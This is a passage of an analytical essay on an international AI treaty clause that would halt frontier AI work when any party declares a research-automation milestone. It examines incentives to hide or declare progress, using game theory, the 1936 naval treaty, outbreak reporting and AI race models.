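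If a treaty sets limits by the size of a computing cluster or training run, a laboratory could stay under them by splitting its work between sites or firms. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 500 trillion operations a second, together they would need about two weeks for a training run of 10^22 operations, the proposal's threshold for requiring approval, and about four years for one of 10^24, its threshold for prohibition. A hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million, could do the larger run in two weeks if they worked together perfectly, but slow connections between distant sites would make it take longer. Many research experiments are small enough to fit on one cluster, however, so a state could hide a thousand small experiments chosen by AI more easily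 than one huge training run.

Negotiators could count all sites under common control as one project and add up every stage of a model's training. Inspectors would still have to find the sites and work out who controls them. Scher and colleagues propose searching for chips using supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site in another's territory.

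A company may also hide its progress from its own government. A halt might protect the whole country, but the company that reports reaching the milestone loses revenue. Joint activation benefits the company somewhat because its competitors at home and abroad have to stop too, but a company with a long lead gains little from that.

Health ministries face a similar problem with outbreak reporting. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a study of field epidemiologists, found political, economic and bureaucratic barriers to reporting below the national level, as well as shortages of staff and testing.

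Some governments might prefer not to know whether a project has reached the milestone. The illustrative clause requires notice within 3 days of *learning* that one has, so a government could avoid giving notice by not asking its companies. The treaty could instead require each government to inspect its own laboratories and hold it responsible for anything a proper inspection would have found.

If several states have reached the milestone, each may wait for another to declare. One declaration stops them all, but the state that makes it has to reveal how far it has come and will probably receive the closest inspection. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose activation is worth 5 points to each state, and each state that declares loses 2. In the symmetric equilibrium with two states, each declares with 60 percent probability, which leaves a 16 percent chance that neither does.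 With four states, the chance that nobody declares is 29 percent, although all four want the clause to activate. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* face a similar temptation, since each would rather stop second.

A fixed reporting date would help prevent states from delaying their reports. If every party had to say on the first day of each month whether it had reached the milestone, a state that had reached it could not wait for the others without lying.

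### The follower's reason to expose the leader

Without a treaty, a follower that discovers its rival's secret progress has little reason to announce it, because the announcement might expose a spy and wouldn't slow anyone down. A joint activation clause gives the follower a reason, since revealing the leader's progress can halt it.

The follower's spying and accusations raise *q*, the chance that hiding is discovered. In the large-lead example, the leader hides when *q* is 50 percent. If *q* rises to 80 percent, the benefit of declaring grows from 6 to 12. That exceeds the loss of 10, so the leader does better to declare.

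Under a ceiling, a distant follower loses little by exposing the leader, because it can progress for months before the limit stops it. A long lead therefore gives the leader more reason to hide and the follower more reason to look. Near parity, the follower would have to stop almost as soon as the leader, so two states that have both reached the milestone might each know the other's secret and keep quiet. In the example, a state near parity gains 9 points from activation and loses 10, so both would prefer silence if nobody else was likely to find out. If their silence brought the chance of discovery below one third, neither would declare.

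Under a self-binding trigger, only the leader would have to stop, so the follower has an even stronger reason to expose it. Joint activation therefore makes the leader more willing to declare its progress, but the follower somewhat less eager to accuse. Which effect is larger depends on how good the follower's intelligence is. If the follower has no sources inside the leading laboratories, its eagerness to accuse adds almost nothing to *q*.

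### Japan's battleships and the treaty of 1936

In the 1930s, Britain, the United States and France had to decide what to do about a secret naval advance that they suspected but couldn't prove. Japan walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936. Two months later the other three signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It required members to tell one another their building programmes each year and to share the details of any large warship at least four months before starting to build it.

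The treaty also contained what diplomats called an escalator clause. If a state outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, any member could exceed them as far as it thought its security required, after notifying and consulting the others. Like joint activation, the clause let one country's advance change every member's obligations, but it loosened them instead of tightening them.

Japan worked hard to hide the battleship *Yamato*, which it began building after the Washington treaty's limits had ended. At Nagasaki, the builders of her sister ship *Musashi* hid the slipway behind huge curtains of sisal rope. Japanese planners wanted ships that the United States couldn't quickly match, and announcing them would have given American designers an early start.

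In February 1938 the three governments told Japan that they had heard persistent reports of ships above the limit. They asked for an assurance that the reports were false, and warned that without one they would have to assume the reports were true. Japan refused to give any information. On 31 March the three governments invoked the escalator clause, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons.

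The three governments activated the clause despite Japan's secrecy because they treated its silence as evidence. But the secrecy did hide the size of the advance, and the new limit was about 19,000 tons below the displacement of the ship that had prompted it. An AI treaty could adopt a similar rule and count a party as having crossed the milestone if it refused to answer by a deadline. This would raise *q* even if inspectors found nothing, though a party could still answer falsely.

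The three governments could act on suspicion because doing so gave them more freedom. A government that activates a joint clause has to halt its own laboratories, so it would probably demand better evidence first. Japan also was not obliged to make a declaration to the treaty's members. The case is therefore useful evidence about detecting secret progress, but not about whether a party would keep a promise to declare its progress.

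### Countries that report outbreaks

Disease reporting provides much more evidence on that question, because governments have long been required to report outbreaks they had reason to hide. International rules issued in 1951 required members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. The WHO could not enforce this, and governments often failed to report outbreaks because they feared losing travel and trade, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (2000).

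The health rules rest on a bargain in which states report outbreaks early and other states, in return, limit the harm their health measures do to trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) traces this bargain to the nineteenth century. Some governments have not kept their side. About a quarter of states imposed travel or trade restrictions in response to H1N1 influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

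Such restrictions fall on the reporting state, not its competitors, so the duty to report works much like a self-binding trigger. Given the declaration condition, we would expect a lot of hiding. Catherine Worsnop's study *Concealing Disease* analysed how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness as well as inability caused delays. If the same holds for AI, better measurement of research automation would solve only part of the problem.

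*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) comes closer to testing the condition itself, because what countries stood to lose or gain by reporting changed over the period it covers. It uses meningitis reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a large outbreak in 1987 associated with the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries then reported cases. The effect was strongest among countries that had reported relatively few cases in earlier years. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting increased among countries that had not reported before.

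These are statistical associations, and other things changed between 1966 and 2002. But reporting fell when it became more harmful to the reporting country and rose when it brought a reward, as the condition implies. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* concludes that in the long term such incentives probably matter more than help with surveillance.

Rewards may also work better than penalties, because a state that declares is certain to get the reward, while a state that hides may escape the penalty. In the large-lead example, a reward of just over 2 points would make the leader declare. The penalty would have to rise by more than 4 points, from 2 to over 6, to have the same effect. But the follower would have to agree to reward a rival that was already ahead, which would be politically difficult.

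Voluntary publication by companies could also fall, as meningitis reporting did. Announcements like those Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 can attract customers and investors. But if the same figures could force a company's laboratories to stop work, the company would have a reason to stop publishing them or to choose less revealing measures. A treaty could therefore reduce what outsiders know, unless it required companies to report.

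Outside sources of information can make it less useful for a state to hide its progress. China reported 300 cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and five deaths to the WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak went back to 16 November 2002. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) says China initially feared that disclosure would harm its economy and trade, and argues that the WHO's access to non-governmental sources has since given states less reason to hide outbreaks. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* found shorter reporting delays where information moved more freely.

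An AI treaty would probably work unevenly. The United States has a freer press than China, so if an American laboratory secretly reached the milestone, the news would be more likely to come out. This helps detection while the United States leads, because an American laboratory is then likely to reach the milestone first. But an American negotiator could object that the clause would catch American laboratories more reliably than Chinese ones.

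A state may report a discovery even when doing so harms it, as South Africa did in late November 2021 when it announced that its scientists had found the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Within days Britain, the United States, the European Union's members and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant had already reached Europe. The South African foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants. But South Africa would have gained little time by staying silent, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found the variant, so *q* in the condition was close to 100 percent.

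If the health rules had worked like a joint activation clause, they would have closed every country's borders to travellers at once. South Africa would not have been singled out, but it would have lost just as many visitors. Joint activation removes the loss a state suffers *relative* to others, but not the loss *c* from stopping. Military rivals care a great deal about relative position, so the clause could encourage honesty about AI more than a similar rule would encourage honesty about disease. It would have less influence on a finance ministry that mainly wanted the income from AI.

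### What rivals learn from a declaration

A rival also learns from a declaration that automated research is possible and that the leader has achieved it. This may not matter much if all parties halt on time, but it matters more if one of them cheats, or when the limits lapse and the race resumes.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used an early version of the race model with the "enmity" parameter to study such information. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

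| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger is always lowest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither can tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while one a full point ahead can choose complete safety.

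Two states that can measure their own progress start in the middle column, and open declarations move them towards the right. This makes the race more dangerous in the upper row and safer in the lower one. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for states to build the trust they need to reach any agreement.

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. By their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20.

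When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety to win. In one of the paper's simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information is the more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. For example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but by 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what extra effort would achieve.

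Near an AI milestone, a small lead may matter a lot, because the state that automates its research first could quickly pull away. States then have more reason to declare when declaring is riskier. Near parity, a state is more willing to declare, but if the halt fails, both sides know they are close and have a strong reason to cut back on safety. A state with a large lead is more likely to hide its progress, although in this model news of a large gap would calm the race.

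Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of gap and information:

| | Rivals are close | One is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are secret | South Africa's nuclear programme, low risk | The missile race of the 1950s, high risk |
| Capabilities are public | The space race, high risk | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without showing the missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its secrecy may have kept its rivals from responding. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't test it.

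The missile race suggests that a state that is behind may overestimate a rival's lead if it suspects the rival has secretly reached the milestone, and may then take more risks to catch up. The declaration condition leaves out this drawback of hiding.

Learning that another state really is ahead may not make a very hostile rival more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model, by Stafford and co-authors, in which a larger gap between rivals raises the risk if they are very hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model takes each state's knowledge as given and includes no treaty, so it can't show whether a state would choose to declare that it had reached the milestone.

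### Revealing the fact and concealing the method

Armed forces face a similar choice over secret weapons. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, discuss capabilities that an enemy can disable once it understands them. In the 1960s, the United States was secretly very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring exposed the secret, the United States took years to recover even part of that ability. But a secret weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, so secrecy also has a political disadvantage.

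Green and Long (2020) find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have or could build a substitute, and if the rival may not be able to counter it. In 1983, for example, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet government was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and Soviet air defence was slow to change its procedures.

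The first state to automate AI research would have two reasons to conceal it. It would have no substitute for the capability, and a strong rival could respond by copying its methods, stealing its models or speeding up its own work. Joint activation weakens the case for secrecy because the rival would breach the treaty by exceeding the limits, but it doesn't prevent theft. The rival could also speed up before the limits take effect, which happens seven days after the notice under the illustrative clause.

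A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does without revealing how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise argues that a navy could disclose the range of its missiles and keep the technical data secret.

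A declaration could be equally brief, because a government need only report that a project has crossed, not how, to start the clause. But the inspectors who arrive two weeks after the halt begins may learn much more, and a leader that fears this will include it in the cost *c*. It might be willing to stop its research but still hide the crossing to keep inspectors out. Inspectors could lower *c* by checking only that large training runs had stopped, without examining the research behind them. In the large-lead example, however, *c* would have to fall from 10 to below 6 before the leader declared, and limiting inspections is unlikely to lower it that much on its own.
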